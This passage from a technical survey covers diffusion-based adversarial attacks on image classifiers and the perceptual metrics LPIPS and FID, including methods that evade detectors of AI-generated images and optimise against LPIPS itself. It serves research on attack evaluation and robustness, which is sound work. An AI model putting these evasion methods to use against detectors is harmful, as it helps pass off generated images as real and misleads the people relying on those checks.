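Pan, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *DiffAdvMAP*, treat the attack as a problem of probability. They draw images from a posterior distribution whose prior comes from the diffusion model, with one constraint that makes the attack succeed and another that ties the image to a reference. In general form, Bayes' rule gives

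posterior(x) ∝ p(x) × (how strongly the classifier errs on x) × (how well x matches the reference).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so a sampler can add three vectors at each step: the score, the classifier's gradient and a pull towards the reference. The result should look natural because p(x) is tiny for unnatural images. However, the prior only discourages such images, because a large classifier factor can make up for a small p(x). If the classifier's factor has enough weight, an unlikely image that fools the classifier decisively can have a higher product than a likely one that barely fools it.

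*ScoreAdv* (2025) also shifts the sampling distribution slightly at each step, and it uses a map of the most important regions in a reference image to keep the result consistent with that image.

The prior can also undo the attack. Chen, Cheng and colleagues illustrated this with two-dimensional points from three overlapping clusters instead of images. Their attack pushed a point towards another class before each denoising step, and each denoising step pulled it back towards its own cluster. Only 10% of runs fooled the classifier. When they steered the denoising itself partly towards the runner-up class, every run succeeded.

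The same change helped on photographs but made the pictures worse. Its stronger setting reduced the victims' accuracy by 5.6 to 15.3 percentage points and raised FID by 5.4 to 9.3. Their attack uses only the victim's output probabilities, not its gradients. *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models* (Wang and Cullina, 2026) uses only the victim's accept-or-reject decisions.

### Drift off the manifold

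A denoising network is reliable on the kind of input it was trained on, a plausible image plus the expected amount of random noise. An attack adds a change aimed at a classifier, which makes the network's noise prediction slightly wrong. The sampler then subtracts the wrong noise, and the next input is a little less like the training data. Wang and colleagues call this cumulative drift off the manifold. They compared the network's predictions along an attacked path with its predictions along the path that reproduces the clean photograph. For attacks that change the latent code at a single point, such as ACA and DiffAttack, the gap between the predictions grew along the path and was widest at the last step.

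Text prompts can make the drift worse. To follow a prompt closely, samplers usually run the network with and without it and amplify the difference between the two predictions, along with any error in that difference. A caption that describes the photograph badly also pulls the picture towards a different scene.

HAM, the attack Wang and colleagues propose, makes a small change at every step and applies corrections. It removes the gradient component along the predicted noise, which they treat as the direction normal to the manifold. It resets the mean and variance of each channel of the latent code to their values on the clean path. It also relies on the model's self-attention instead of a text prompt.

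These corrections constrain very little. A typical Stable Diffusion latent code has 16,384 dimensions, and the projection removes one of them. Shuffling all the positions within a channel would leave its mean and variance unchanged but destroy the picture. HAM's measured gains over DiffAttack are also uneven. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, HAM had a slightly lower FID (61.9 against 62.9) and a lower LPIPS (0.197 against 0.237). With Inception-v3, its LPIPS was again lower, but its FID was higher (64.7 against 62.2).

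### Smooth texture, broken letters and a different scene

Even without drift, denoising loses detail. As in image restoration, averaging many plausible pictures gives a blurry one, and fine texture is lost first. In the bell-curve example, suppose a texture has a variance of 1. Denoising keeps half its contrast when σ² is 1 but only a tenth when σ² is 9, where 92% of the wall colour survives. A sampler that takes many small steps can restore the contrast, but it invents the texture instead of recovering the photograph's own. One that takes a few large steps tends to leave surfaces too smooth. Smoothing should therefore appear in areas such as foliage, skin or brick, but we can't tell from this reasoning how often a viewer would notice it.

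Invented texture does the most damage to text in an image. Stable Diffusion's encoder reduces each 8 by 8 block of colour pixels, or 192 numbers, to 4, so the decoder can only approximate the strokes of small letters. Gravel still looks like gravel when every pebble has changed slightly, but a letter whose strokes have changed slightly may turn into a different letter or stop being a letter at all. Chen, Cheng and colleagues report that their attack mainly changed fine textures, and give terrain and a licence plate as examples. A viewer could easily miss the changes to the terrain, but would probably notice those to the plate when trying to read it.

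Other attacks leave cruder artifacts. In the images Chen, Cheng and colleagues compared, APA distorted a brick wall and left scribble-like patterns on a racetrack.

An edit can also produce a plausible picture of something else. ACA added a second aircraft to one photograph and redrew the surroundings of a van, a tank and a motorcyclist. Chen, Li and colleagues acknowledge that the main subject sometimes changes and suggest that poor automatic captions cause this. The attack fails if the subject changes too much, for example if a 5 becomes a realistic 6.

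A diffusion-based attack can produce images that are more like photographs as a set, as measured by FID, but individually further from their originals, as measured by LPIPS. In Wang and colleagues' tests with a ResNet-50 surrogate, ACA had a better FID than the pixel attack DIM (71.2 against 77.4) but a much worse LPIPS (0.725 against 0.411). ACA had the better FID with three of the four surrogates and the worse LPIPS with all four.

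*ObjectAdv* (Zhao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) edits only the object, to keep the rest of the scene intact. It locates the object with cross-attention maps, takes the rest of the latent code from the clean photograph, and applies a smoothing step to hide the seam. This protects the background but concentrates the change on the part that determines the label. In the late denoising steps, the method also prompts the model with the name of a closely related category. A similarity score can't establish whether an edited bird, for example, is still the same species, so a person has to judge.

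To find out how much other attacks depend on visible distortion, Zhao and colleagues counted a success only if the image's PSNR relative to the original was at least 22 decibels. PSNR measures squared pixel error on a logarithmic scale, and this threshold allows a root-mean-square difference of up to about 20 steps out of 255. Against ResNet-50, ACA's success rate fell from 90.0% to 12.5% and DiffAttack's from 96.3% to 54.2%, while ObjectAdv's fell only from 99.2% to 98.5%.

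Zhao and colleagues conclude that distortion accounts for much of these attacks' success. The drop shows that most of ACA's successes involve large changes, but PSNR doesn't distinguish distortion from harmless edits. The picture with the pale green wall described earlier would have a PSNR of about 20 decibels and fail the test, even though it looks natural.

### The model's manifold and the manifold of photographs

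A diffusion model's manifold, the set of pictures it can produce, only approximates the manifold of photographs, as with any decoder. In *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) attacked detectors, which are classifiers that separate photographs from AI-generated images. They gave Stable Diffusion a fixed prompt, such as "photo of a cat", and adjusted only the starting noise until the detector classified the picture as real. Every picture in the search was an unmodified output of the unchanged model, so all of them lay on its manifold. The detectors had still correctly identified the initial pictures as generated, which shows that pictures on the model's manifold can be distinguished from photographs.

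The search produced six successful pictures for each of 1,000 object names. Zhou and colleagues added these 6,000 pictures, labelled as generated, to a detector's training data. Its average accuracy on images from eight generators rose from 79.2% to 94.6%, compared with 83.5% at most after training on images from pixel attacks. When the team repeated the latent attack on 100 object names, it succeeded 75% of the time against the original detector and 25% against the retrained one. The pictures that had passed as real apparently still contained traces of the generator that a detector could learn to find.

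People may not see such traces, so the result doesn't show that the pictures look artificial. As evidence of quality, Zhou and colleagues report a CLIP score, which uses a neural network to rate how well a picture matches its prompt. The score averaged 28.05 before the attack and 28.18 after. A picture of a cat with slightly waxy fur would match its prompt about as well as a photograph would, so the score is better evidence that the subject stayed the same than that the picture looks real.

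### What the current scores show

The claims that ACA, HAM, ObjectAdv and the attacks of Chen, Cheng and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues produce natural-looking images are based on metrics and the researchers' own inspection of example pictures. A separate project, the SCOOTER study, collected human ratings of ACA and DiffAttack.

The widest recent comparison is by Chen, Cheng and colleagues, who used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and eleven victim models. Besides LPIPS and FID, they report three metrics that need a definition:

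- DISTS is a full-reference metric that compares texture and structure separately in neural-network features, so it tolerates one patch of grass in place of another.
- NIQE is a no-reference metric that measures how far an image's local brightness statistics are from those of undistorted photographs.
- BRISQUE is a no-reference metric that turns similar statistics into a quality score, using a formula fitted to people's ratings of distorted photographs.

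Lower is better for all five. The last column gives the victims' average accuracy after the attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Images | LPIPS | DISTS | NIQE | BRISQUE | FID | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | – | – | 5.64 | 17.58 | 57.8 | 89.4% |
| Chen, Cheng and colleagues, strongest version without class steering | 0.107 | 0.117 | 5.20 | 16.97 | 59.6 | 12.1% |
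| The same, steered towards the runner-up class | 0.164 | 0.167 | 5.17 | 17.84 | 67.4 | 6.1% |
| DiffAttack | 0.143 | 0.155 | 5.83 | 18.00 | 65.4 | 39.4% |
| ACA | 0.386 | 0.259 | 7.52 | 26.47 | 64.8 | 38.6% |
| APA, stronger version | 0.220 | 0.203 | 5.50 | 24.40 | 72.0 | 17.7% |
| NatADiff | 0.738 | 0.410 | 6.74 | 18.06 | 66.1 | 34.3% |
| S²I-FGSM (pixel attack) | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported | 77.2 | 41.9% |
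| PI-FGSM (pixel attack) | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported | 94.0 | 44.3% |

Every diffusion-based attack has a lower FID than both pixel attacks. FID is the only metric on which the table can compare the two families, so the table doesn't show whether the diffusion-based attacks stay closer to their originals. The accuracy figures are not directly comparable, because the attack by Chen, Cheng and colleagues queries the victim model itself, while the others rely on a surrogate.

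The metrics also rank the attacks differently. ACA has a better FID than APA, but APA has better LPIPS, DISTS, NIQE and BRISQUE scores. Steering towards the runner-up class makes every score worse except NIQE, which improves slightly. NatADiff generates a new picture from a class name instead of editing a photograph, so its LPIPS compares two different pictures and is by far the worst. Its BRISQUE is close to that of real photographs.

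Some altered images score better than the photographs they came from. One attack lowers NIQE, where lower is better, from 5.64 for the unaltered photographs to 5.20. In 2023, Chen, Li and colleagues similarly found that ACA's images scored better than the originals on all five no-reference metrics they used. They suggest that these metrics were trained on images chosen for their looks, some of them retouched, so a small edit can count as an improvement. Because such metrics reward attractive pictures, a better score can't show that an image is more realistic than a real photograph.

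An image can have a low LPIPS even when its pixels have changed substantially. For the strongest version without class steering, the average PSNR is 23.3 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 17 steps out of 255. An 8/255 pixel budget would limit the change in every value to 8 steps. Much of the change seems to come from passing the photograph through the diffusion model. One variant alters a single number of the latent code at a time and leaves the victim models 79.6% accurate, yet its images still differ from the originals by about 15 steps.

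That weak variant also has the best LPIPS and DISTS in the comparison, at 0.077 and 0.085. An attack that changes the image very little will score well on any measure of closeness even if it usually fails, so quality scores mean little without the success rate.

Scores from different papers are not interchangeable either. Three teams ran ACA and DiffAttack on the same collection of 1,000 photographs:

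| Measured by | ACA, FID | DiffAttack, FID | ACA, LPIPS | DiffAttack, LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 71.2 | 62.9 | 0.725 | 0.237 |
| Chen, Cheng and colleagues | 64.8 | 65.4 | 0.386 | 0.143 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 45.6 | 62.6 | 0.336 | 0.137 |

All three teams found DiffAttack closer to the original than ACA on LPIPS, though their values for ACA differ by a factor of two. On FID, they disagree even about the order. DiffAttack is clearly better in the first row, about level in the second and clearly worse in the third. Zhao and colleagues probably used a different reference set, since they report an FID of 26.8 for their own attack, far below the 57.8 that both other teams report for unaltered photographs.

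## LPIPS: a distance learned from human judgements, then used and attacked as a limit

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, built LPIPS from the internal features of an image classifier, then adjusted it to match people's choices between distorted images. A lower value means that the altered image is closer to its original, but LPIPS has no unit and no obvious point at which a person would start to notice the change. The average LPIPS of the diffusion-based attacks ranged from below 0.1 to above 0.7.

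### From two images to one number

L2 distance compares two images one pixel value at a time and ignores patterns. Blurring, for example, is obvious to a viewer but produces only a small L2 distance. LPIPS compares the images after a neural network has processed them, often AlexNet, an early classifier trained on ImageNet. Each layer of the network produces a grid with a list of numbers at each position, one per channel. A channel in an early layer might respond to edges at a certain angle, and one in a later layer to a more complex texture or shape.

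The calculation has five steps:

1. Run both images through the network and keep the output of several layers (five for AlexNet).
2. At each grid position, divide the list of channel values by its length, so that the new list has length 1.
3. Subtract one image's list from the other's, and multiply each channel's difference by that channel's weight.
4. Square the results and add them up over the channels.
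5. Average over all positions in the layer, then add the layers' averages together.

As a formula,

d(x, x₀) = Σ_l (1 / (H_l W_l)) Σ_{i,j} ‖ w_l ⊙ (ŷ_{l,ij} − ŷ⁰_{l,ij}) ‖²

where l is the layer, H_l and W_l are the height and width of its grid, ŷ and ŷ⁰ are the length-1 lists for the two images at position (i, j), w_l holds the channel weights, and ⊙ means multiplication channel by channel.

Suppose a layer has two channels, both with weight 1, and their values at one position in the original image form the vector (3, 4). Dividing this vector by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). If the altered image has (4, 3) at that position, the result is (0.8, 0.6), and the position contributes 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 to the distance. If the altered image has (6, 8), the result is again (0.6, 0.8), and the position contributes 0. The distance therefore depends on the mix of patterns at a position, not their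 overall strength. When all the weights are 1, each position contributes 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two vectors.

The normalisation therefore makes a given change count for more where the features are weak. Adding 1 to the first channel contributes about 0.02 if the original values are 3 and 4, but about 0.38 if they are 0.3 and 0.4. Human vision has a similar property called masking, which makes faint noise easier to see on a smooth surface than in a busy texture. The resemblance is only rough, because Zhang and colleagues did not fit the normalisation to measurements of masking.

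The averaging in the last step dilutes local damage. If 1% of the positions in a layer each contribute 1, the layer's average rises by 0.01, the same as if every position contributed 0.01. An attack that makes a licence plate unreadable may therefore add very little to the score, even though a viewer would see the problem at once. The dilution is weaker in the later layers, where each position responds to a larger part of the picture.

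The formula also has no term for picture size, screen brightness or viewing distance. People's sensitivity to contrast depends on how fine a pattern appears to the eye, so speckle that is visible at arm's length can disappear from across a room, even though its LPIPS value is the same.

### Half a million choices between damaged patches

To collect judgements, Zhang and colleagues cut 64×64-pixel patches from photographs and distorted them in 425 ways. Some distortions were ordinary operations, such as noise, blur, colour shifts, small displacements, warps and JPEG compression, used singly or in pairs. The rest came from 96 neural networks that the team briefly trained on tasks such as removing noise or adding colour, so that their outputs would have typical defects. Small patches made it easier to cover many kinds of image and reduced the influence of the scene's content.

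In the main task, workers on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk saw an original patch and two damaged versions, and chose the version closer to the original, taking about three seconds per choice. The team collected about 484,000 choices. About 134,500 of these were about the outputs of real algorithms, and the team used them only for testing.

Let d₀ and d₁ be the distances of the two versions from the original, and h the share of people who chose the second version. A small extra network G turns the two distances into a predicted share, ĥ = G(d₀, d₁), and training minimises

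−h log ĥ − (1 − h) log(1 − ĥ).

In the simplest version of LPIPS, training adjusts only G and the channel weights, of which AlexNet has 1,152. The weights cannot be negative, because a larger difference in a feature should not reduce the distance between two images. After training, about half of AlexNet's channel weights were zero, including 80% of those in the first layer but only 28% in the fifth. The metric therefore makes little direct use of the first layer, which responds to the finest local patterns, although those patterns still affect the later layers.

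This training can't produce a visibility threshold, because people only said which of two versions was closer to the original, and both might have been obviously damaged. The scale is also arbitrary, because doubling every weight would quadruple every distance and G could learn to compensate. The training data also include no damage made by searching for changes that fool a network, as adversarial attacks do.

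Zhang and colleagues worried that people choosing the "closer" version could decide whether to attend to, say, colour or shape, so they ran a second task with a right answer. People saw an original patch for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and another patch for one second, then said whether the two patches were the same. The researchers collected three answers for each of 9,600 damaged patches.

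People called 27.9% of the damaged patches the same as the original. They also called at least 12% of identical pairs different. Each person saw 32 identical pairs and 8 with heavy noise, and people answered "same" for 70.4% of these 40 pairs. The share of identical pairs called different is 12% if nobody missed the heavy noise, and higher if anyone did.

A good metric should give its smallest distances to the image pairs that people mistake for identical. Zhang and colleagues scored a range of metrics on this and on the "which is closer" task, and metrics that did well on one tended to do well on the other (correlation 0.93). The correlation compares metrics with each other, so it doesn't identify an LPIPS value below which people stop seeing a difference.

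### Agreement with people

On the "which is closer" task, a metric earns credit equal to the share of people who agree with it, so guessing scores 50% on average. If four out of five people judge one version closer, a metric that picks that version scores 80%. A person who picks it with 80% probability scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. A metric that always picked the majority's choice would therefore score higher than people do.

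The table includes three older metrics besides L2 distance. SSIM compares the local brightness, contrast and structure of two images, and equals 1 when they are identical. FSIMc is a similar, later metric. HDR-VDP predicts which differences are visible under given lighting. VGG is a larger classifier than AlexNet.

| Metric | Artificial damage | Outputs of real algorithms | All six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
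| People | 82.6% | 69.5% | 73.9% |
| L2 distance | 68.9% | 60.3% | 63.2% |
| SSIM | 69.7% | 59.8% | 63.1% |
| FSIMc | 70.0% | 60.6% | 63.8% |
| HDR-VDP | 67.1% | 58.5% | 61.4% |
| Untrained network | 70.6% | 61.1% | 64.3% |
| AlexNet features, equal weights | 76.8% | 65.0% | 68.9% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 78.7% | 65.3% | 69.8% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 79.4% | 64.1% | 69.2% |

LPIPS agrees with people more often than the older metrics do, but most of the improvement comes from the classifier's features rather than the human judgements. On the outputs of real algorithms, the learned weights added only 0.3 percentage points to AlexNet's score. When Zhang and colleagues trained all of AlexNet, its score on artificial damage rose to 80.6%, but its score on real outputs fell to 64.3%. The closer fit to the kinds of damage seen in training did not carry over to other kinds, and adversarial changes differ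 even more from the training damage.

The advantage of LPIPS over L2 distance also varies with the kind of image. For frame interpolation, which creates extra frames for a video, LPIPS with AlexNet scored 63.2% and L2 scored 55.0%. For automatic colourisation, LPIPS with AlexNet scored 65.3%, only slightly above L2 at 63.5%, and LPIPS with VGG scored slightly below L2 at 62.5%. This is a reason for caution when a paper uses LPIPS to justify an attack that recolours photographs.

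On TID2013, an older collection of distorted images, FSIMc did slightly better than AlexNet's features. Zhang and colleagues think their results differ because their data include shifts and warps, which metrics like SSIM were not designed to handle. In examples where SSIM disagreed with a distance based on another network's features, the network-based distance was more sensitive to blur and less sensitive to noise whose neighbouring pixels vary together. If LPIPS behaves the same way, it should penalise the smooth surfaces that some diffusion-based attacks leave, and penalise smooth noise less than fine speckle.

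### Reference values

LPIPS distances are easier to interpret when compared with those of everyday edits. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, attacked models that answer questions about pictures. Their attack leaves the answer unchanged but makes the model more confident when wrong and less confident when right. For comparison, they also measured how much two harmless edits change a picture: saving it as a high-quality JPEG, and cropping it by two pixels and resizing it.

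The table sets their results beside those of Eddoubi and colleagues for the adversarial images in RAID.

| Change | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG at quality 95 | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues' attack, 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Two-pixel crop and resize | 0.074 | 0.696 |
| RAID, 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| RAID, 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| RAID, 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The attack and the crop have almost the same LPIPS, but only the crop, like a small sideways shift, leaves the picture typical of photographs. Similar LPIPS therefore doesn't mean that the two changes are equally noticeable or equally natural. SSIM separates them clearly, but the harmless crop gets a much worse score than the attack.

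LPIPS also varied widely around these averages. The mean for Khanmohammadi and colleagues' attack was 0.067, but individual images reached 0.385 under the same pixel budget. In RAID at 8/255, the mean was 0.09 and the standard deviation was 0.07. Neither group claims that its changes are invisible. Khanmohammadi and colleagues say that theirs are visible on close inspection in a minority of images. Eddoubi and colleagues don't call RAID's changes imperceptible because LPIPS and SSIM measure distortion, not whether a person can see it.

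Twice the LPIPS value also does not mean twice the change. In RAID, doubling the pixel budget from 8/255 to 16/255 multiplied LPIPS by 2.7, and doubling it again multiplied it by 1.7. The formula squares the feature differences, so each doubling would have quadrupled the score if the features responded in proportion to the noise.

Diffusion-based attacks have higher LPIPS scores than the appearance of their images might suggest. The three teams that tested ACA reported average scores between 0.34 and 0.73, close to or above the value for RAID's strongest noise. ACA's images need not look as damaged as images with that noise, because the attack redraws parts of the scene, which can greatly change the features that LPIPS compares without leaving an obvious defect.

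A low LPIPS score can also be misleading. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) compares its attacks with JPEG compression, blur and noise. JPEG scored lower on LPIPS than the attacks did, despite introducing significant artefacts. The harmless JPEG in the table was nearly lossless, so its LPIPS score of 0.006 doesn't show how heavier compression would score.

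LPIPS is more useful for comparing two versions of the same attack on the same photographs. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, studied attacks that limit the sum of absolute changes to pixel values. Such attacks tend to make large changes to a few values. The researchers capped the change to any single value and enforced the cap throughout the attack's search. With caps of at most 32/255, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the largest change typically fell by 80%. On ImageNet, selected caps also lowered LPIPS.

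Capping an attack can change which photographs it succeeds on, so average LPIPS could fall just because the harder photographs have dropped out. Shirian and colleagues therefore also compared scores on the photographs where both versions of the attack succeeded. They interpret the lower LPIPS as less measured distortion and do not conclude that the changes were invisible.

Another fair comparison holds the success rate constant. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* varied the pixel budget from 2/255 to 32/255 and compared attacks at the budgets where they succeeded equally often. Attacks that transferred better to unseen models had looked worse at a fixed budget, but at equal success rates they scored better on almost every quality metric because they needed a smaller budget. The paper also adds a penalty on the largest pixel change, which lowered LPIPS by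 31% for one standard attack while keeping its success rate competitive.

### LPIPS in place of a pixel budget

Researchers have also used LPIPS to decide which images an attack may produce. The 2021 ImageNet contest included it in the score that attackers tried to maximise, and Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used it as the limit on alterations. Nobody can compute the set of all alterations that people can't see, so they approximated it by allowing every alteration within a fixed distance in a network's features.

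Their distance differs slightly from the usual LPIPS. It gives every channel a weight of 1 and takes the square root of the total. Let φ(x) be all the length-1 lists for image x, joined into one long vector, with each layer divided by the square root of its number of positions. An altered image x̃ counts as a success if

f(x̃) ≠ y and ‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖₂ ≤ ε,

where f is the classifier, y the correct label and ε the limit. A limit of 0.5 corresponds to 0.25 before the square root. Neither number is comparable with the values in the table above, which come from versions of LPIPS that take no square root. The choice of network matters as well: distances from AlexNet tend to be about twice those from ResNet-50.

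A limit on LPIPS distance can cover changes that a pixel budget treats very differently, such as faint noise, small distortions of shape and shifts of colour. It keeps the altered image close to one photograph in a network's feature space but doesn't require the result to be typical of photographs in general, so it is not a manifold constraint.

Searching within the limit is harder than staying within a pixel budget, because the network makes the boundary irregular. Laidlaw and colleagues developed two methods. Perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD) adapts the standard pixel attack. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the pixels into the resulting change in φ, and g the gradient of the classifier's loss. Each step solves

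maximise g · δ, subject to ‖Jδ‖₂ ≤ η,

where η is the size of the step as measured in the features. The solution points along (JᵀJ)⁻¹g. Inverting so large a matrix would take too long, so the attack approximates the result with five rounds of the conjugate gradient method, which only needs to multiply the matrix by single vectors. If the image has gone beyond the limit, a form of Newton's method brings it back, usually in two or three steps.

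The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) replaces the strict limit with a penalty:

maximise L(f(x̃), y) − λ max(0, ‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖₂ − ε).

Here L is the highest raw score of any wrong class minus that of the correct class. The penalty is zero within the limit and grows in proportion to any excess. The attack runs five rounds, starting with λ at 0.01 and multiplying it by 10 whenever a round ends outside the limit. If the final image is still outside, the attack moves it back within the limit as PPGD does.

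Laidlaw and colleagues then trained classifiers on images from a faster version of LPA and tested them against five other attacks. Two add noise, one within an L-infinity limit and one within an L2 limit. The others alter the picture's JPEG coefficients, bend its shapes slightly (StAdv) or recolour it (ReColorAdv). The best classifier had trained on none of these five attacks, but it classified 32.5% of test images correctly under all of them. Training on L2 attacks gave 12.3%, and training on L-infinity attacks gave 0.5%.

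This is indirect evidence that a single limit on the features covers several kinds of change. The protection lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 72.6%, compared with 89.1% after ordinary training. It was also far from complete, since LPA still reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2.4%.

### What the correlation of 0.94 covers

To test whether people notice changes within these limits, Laidlaw and colleagues repeated the "same or different" task with adversarial images. They used the five attacks plus PPGD and LPA, each at three strengths, and collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. Each picture again appeared for one second. People called only 4.1% of identical pairs different, so the higher figures below mostly reflect changes they saw.

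| Attack | Noticed at small limit | Noticed at medium limit | Noticed at large limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity noise (2, 4 and 8/255) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 noise | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG coefficients | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| StAdv (bent shapes) | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| ReColorAdv (recolouring) | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD (limits of 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA (limits of 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

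A budget of 8/255 doesn't guarantee invisibility. In the first row, people noticed the change in 39% of pairs, despite having only a second to look at each picture. That figure may not apply to every attack with the same budget, because these attacks targeted classifiers trained to resist them, which can give the changes more visible structure than ordinary adversarial noise.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the average LPIPS distance for each attack at each strength with the share of image pairs in which people noticed a difference. The correlation was 0.94 when LPIPS used AlexNet, so LPIPS works well for comparing attacks. L2 distance correlated less well because it gives very different values to different kinds of change. Even an untrained network did better than L2, so part of the advantage comes from the structure of the calculation.

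However, the correlation is between averages, and it pools attacks of different strengths. Making an attack stronger raises its LPIPS and also makes its changes easier to see. The averages would therefore rise together, and the correlation could still be 0.94, even if LPIPS had no relation to which images people noticed within one attack at one strength. The result doesn't show that LPIPS predicts which of two images from the same attack at the same strength a person is more likely to notice. The SCOOTER study later tested LPIPS against ratings of individual images from unrestricted attacks.

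The table shows that two attacks with the same LPIPS limit can differ in how visible their changes are. At a limit of 0.5, people noticed 9% of PPGD's changes and 27% of LPA's. The limit is a maximum, so PPGD's changes may have stayed further below it, but nobody could have predicted the difference from the limit alone.

### When the score becomes the target

A metric that works well on ordinary distortions can fail once an attack optimises against it. PPGD's step formula shows why. The factor (JᵀJ)⁻¹ divides the gradient in each direction by the square of the features' response to a change in that direction. If the features respond ten times as strongly to one pattern of pixels as to another, and both patterns are equally good at fooling the classifier, the step goes 100 times as far along the pattern with the weaker response.

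This does no harm if people are also insensitive to that pattern, but if they are not, the attack can make a visible change that hardly counts towards the limit. LPA uses a different formula, but it also benefits from finding changes that raise the classifier's loss a lot and the distance only a little. At the limit of 0.5, it succeeded on 98.4% of images, compared with 68.6% for PPGD, and people noticed its changes three times as often.

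Using LPIPS as a limit also removes its value as evidence that the changes are hard to see. Every image that such an attack returns has a low LPIPS distance by construction, just as every image from a pixel attack stays within its pixel limit. Testing whether the changes are hard to see requires human viewers, or at least a metric that the search did not use.

Demchenko and colleagues show the opposite failure, a high score for a small change. They attacked detectors that use LPIPS to identify generated images. These detectors rely on the observation that the encoder and decoder of a generator such as Stable Diffusion reproduce the generator's own pictures more accurately than they reproduce photographs. AEROBLADE, for example, encodes and decodes a picture, measures the LPIPS distance between the picture and its reconstruction, and classifies the picture as generated if the distance is small.

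One of their attacks looks for a small change η that makes this distance as large as possible:

maximise LPIPS(x + η, dec(enc(x + η))), subject to a cap on the L-infinity norm of η.

With a cap of 3/255, the altered pictures had an average LPIPS distance of about 0.38 from their originals, while SSIM stayed near 0.96. RAID's images needed a budget of 32/255 to reach a similar LPIPS, and their SSIM was 0.47. A second attack by Demchenko and colleagues changes the latent code as much as possible and does not use LPIPS. With the 3/255 cap, its pictures had an LPIPS of about 0.24 and an SSIM similar to the first attack's.

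At 3/255 or 4/255, both attacks generally made the detectors no better than guessing. The first attack was considerably weaker when it used mean squared error instead of LPIPS. This suggests that it works partly by exploiting LPIPS itself, not only by making the picture harder to reconstruct.

Demchenko and colleagues take the higher LPIPS to mean that the first attack's changes are more visible. They may be right, but they report no test with human viewers, and an attack that follows the gradient of LPIPS could raise the score faster than it raises visibility. SSIM can't resolve this either, since it matched human judgements of ordinary damage less often than LPIPS did.

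An inflated LPIPS score is unsurprising, because the metric uses AlexNet, an ordinary classifier. Such classifiers are especially sensitive to off-manifold noise, so faint noise with the right pattern can change AlexNet's features greatly, as Alfarra and colleagues showed for FID's network.

Robust training reduces this sensitivity in classifiers and could do the same for a network that measures distance. It would not remove the need for human viewers, because a more robust network would still respond to some changes less than people do, and an attack with LPIPS as its limit could exploit those changes.

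## FID: what it computes and why small sets of altered images distort it

Unlike LPIPS, Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) scores a whole set of images. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to judge image generators, which can produce as many images as a test needs. Attack papers often compute it from about a thousand altered photographs. With so few images, much of the score can reflect the size and content of the set rather than the alterations.

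### From two sets of images to one number

To compute FID:

1. Resize every image to 299 by 299 pixels and run it through Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet. Keep the 2,048 numbers (features) from its last pooling layer, just before the class scores.
2. Average each feature over all the images in a set. This gives each set a list of 2,048 means, μ.
3. Compute each set's covariance matrix, Σ, a grid of 2,048 by 2,048 numbers. The diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries measure how far two features rise and fall together.
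4. Put the means and covariances of the two sets into the Fréchet formula:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal, and the power ½ means a matrix square root. A lower score means the two sets are more alike.

The formula gives the smallest average squared distance that the points in one set's feature cloud must move to reproduce the other set's cloud, if both clouds are Gaussian (bell-shaped in every direction). This distance is hard to calculate for clouds of arbitrary shape but has an exact solution for Gaussian ones, so Heusel and colleagues assume that the features are Gaussian. They chose this shape because it has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, which means that it adds the least further structure.

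FID assumes that Inception features follow a normal distribution, but they don't. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues point out in *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) that the features are never negative and that about 2% of them are exactly zero. FID still gives a usable number, but a score of 0 means only that the means and covariances match. For example, a feature that equals 0 in half of the images and 2 in the rest has the same mean and variance as a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so FID would treat the two as identical.

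Heusel and colleagues tested FID on images of celebrities' faces. They disturbed a set of 50,000 faces with noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls, or black and white dots, or replaced some of the faces with unrelated ImageNet pictures, and then compared the set with the full collection. FID rose with the strength of every disturbance, but even the mildest versions were severe. For example, random noise made up at least a quarter of every image in the noise test, and ImageNet pictures replaced at least a quarter of the faces in the replacement test. The tests show that FID responds to heavy damage in a large set, whereas attack papers use small sets of subtly edited images.

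### A faint change everywhere, or a glaring one in a hundred

With a single feature, the covariance matrix is just the variance, and the formula becomes

FID = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²,

where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose that the feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the original photographs. One attack raises it by 0.127 in every image. The standard deviation stays the same, so FID is 0.127², or about 0.016.

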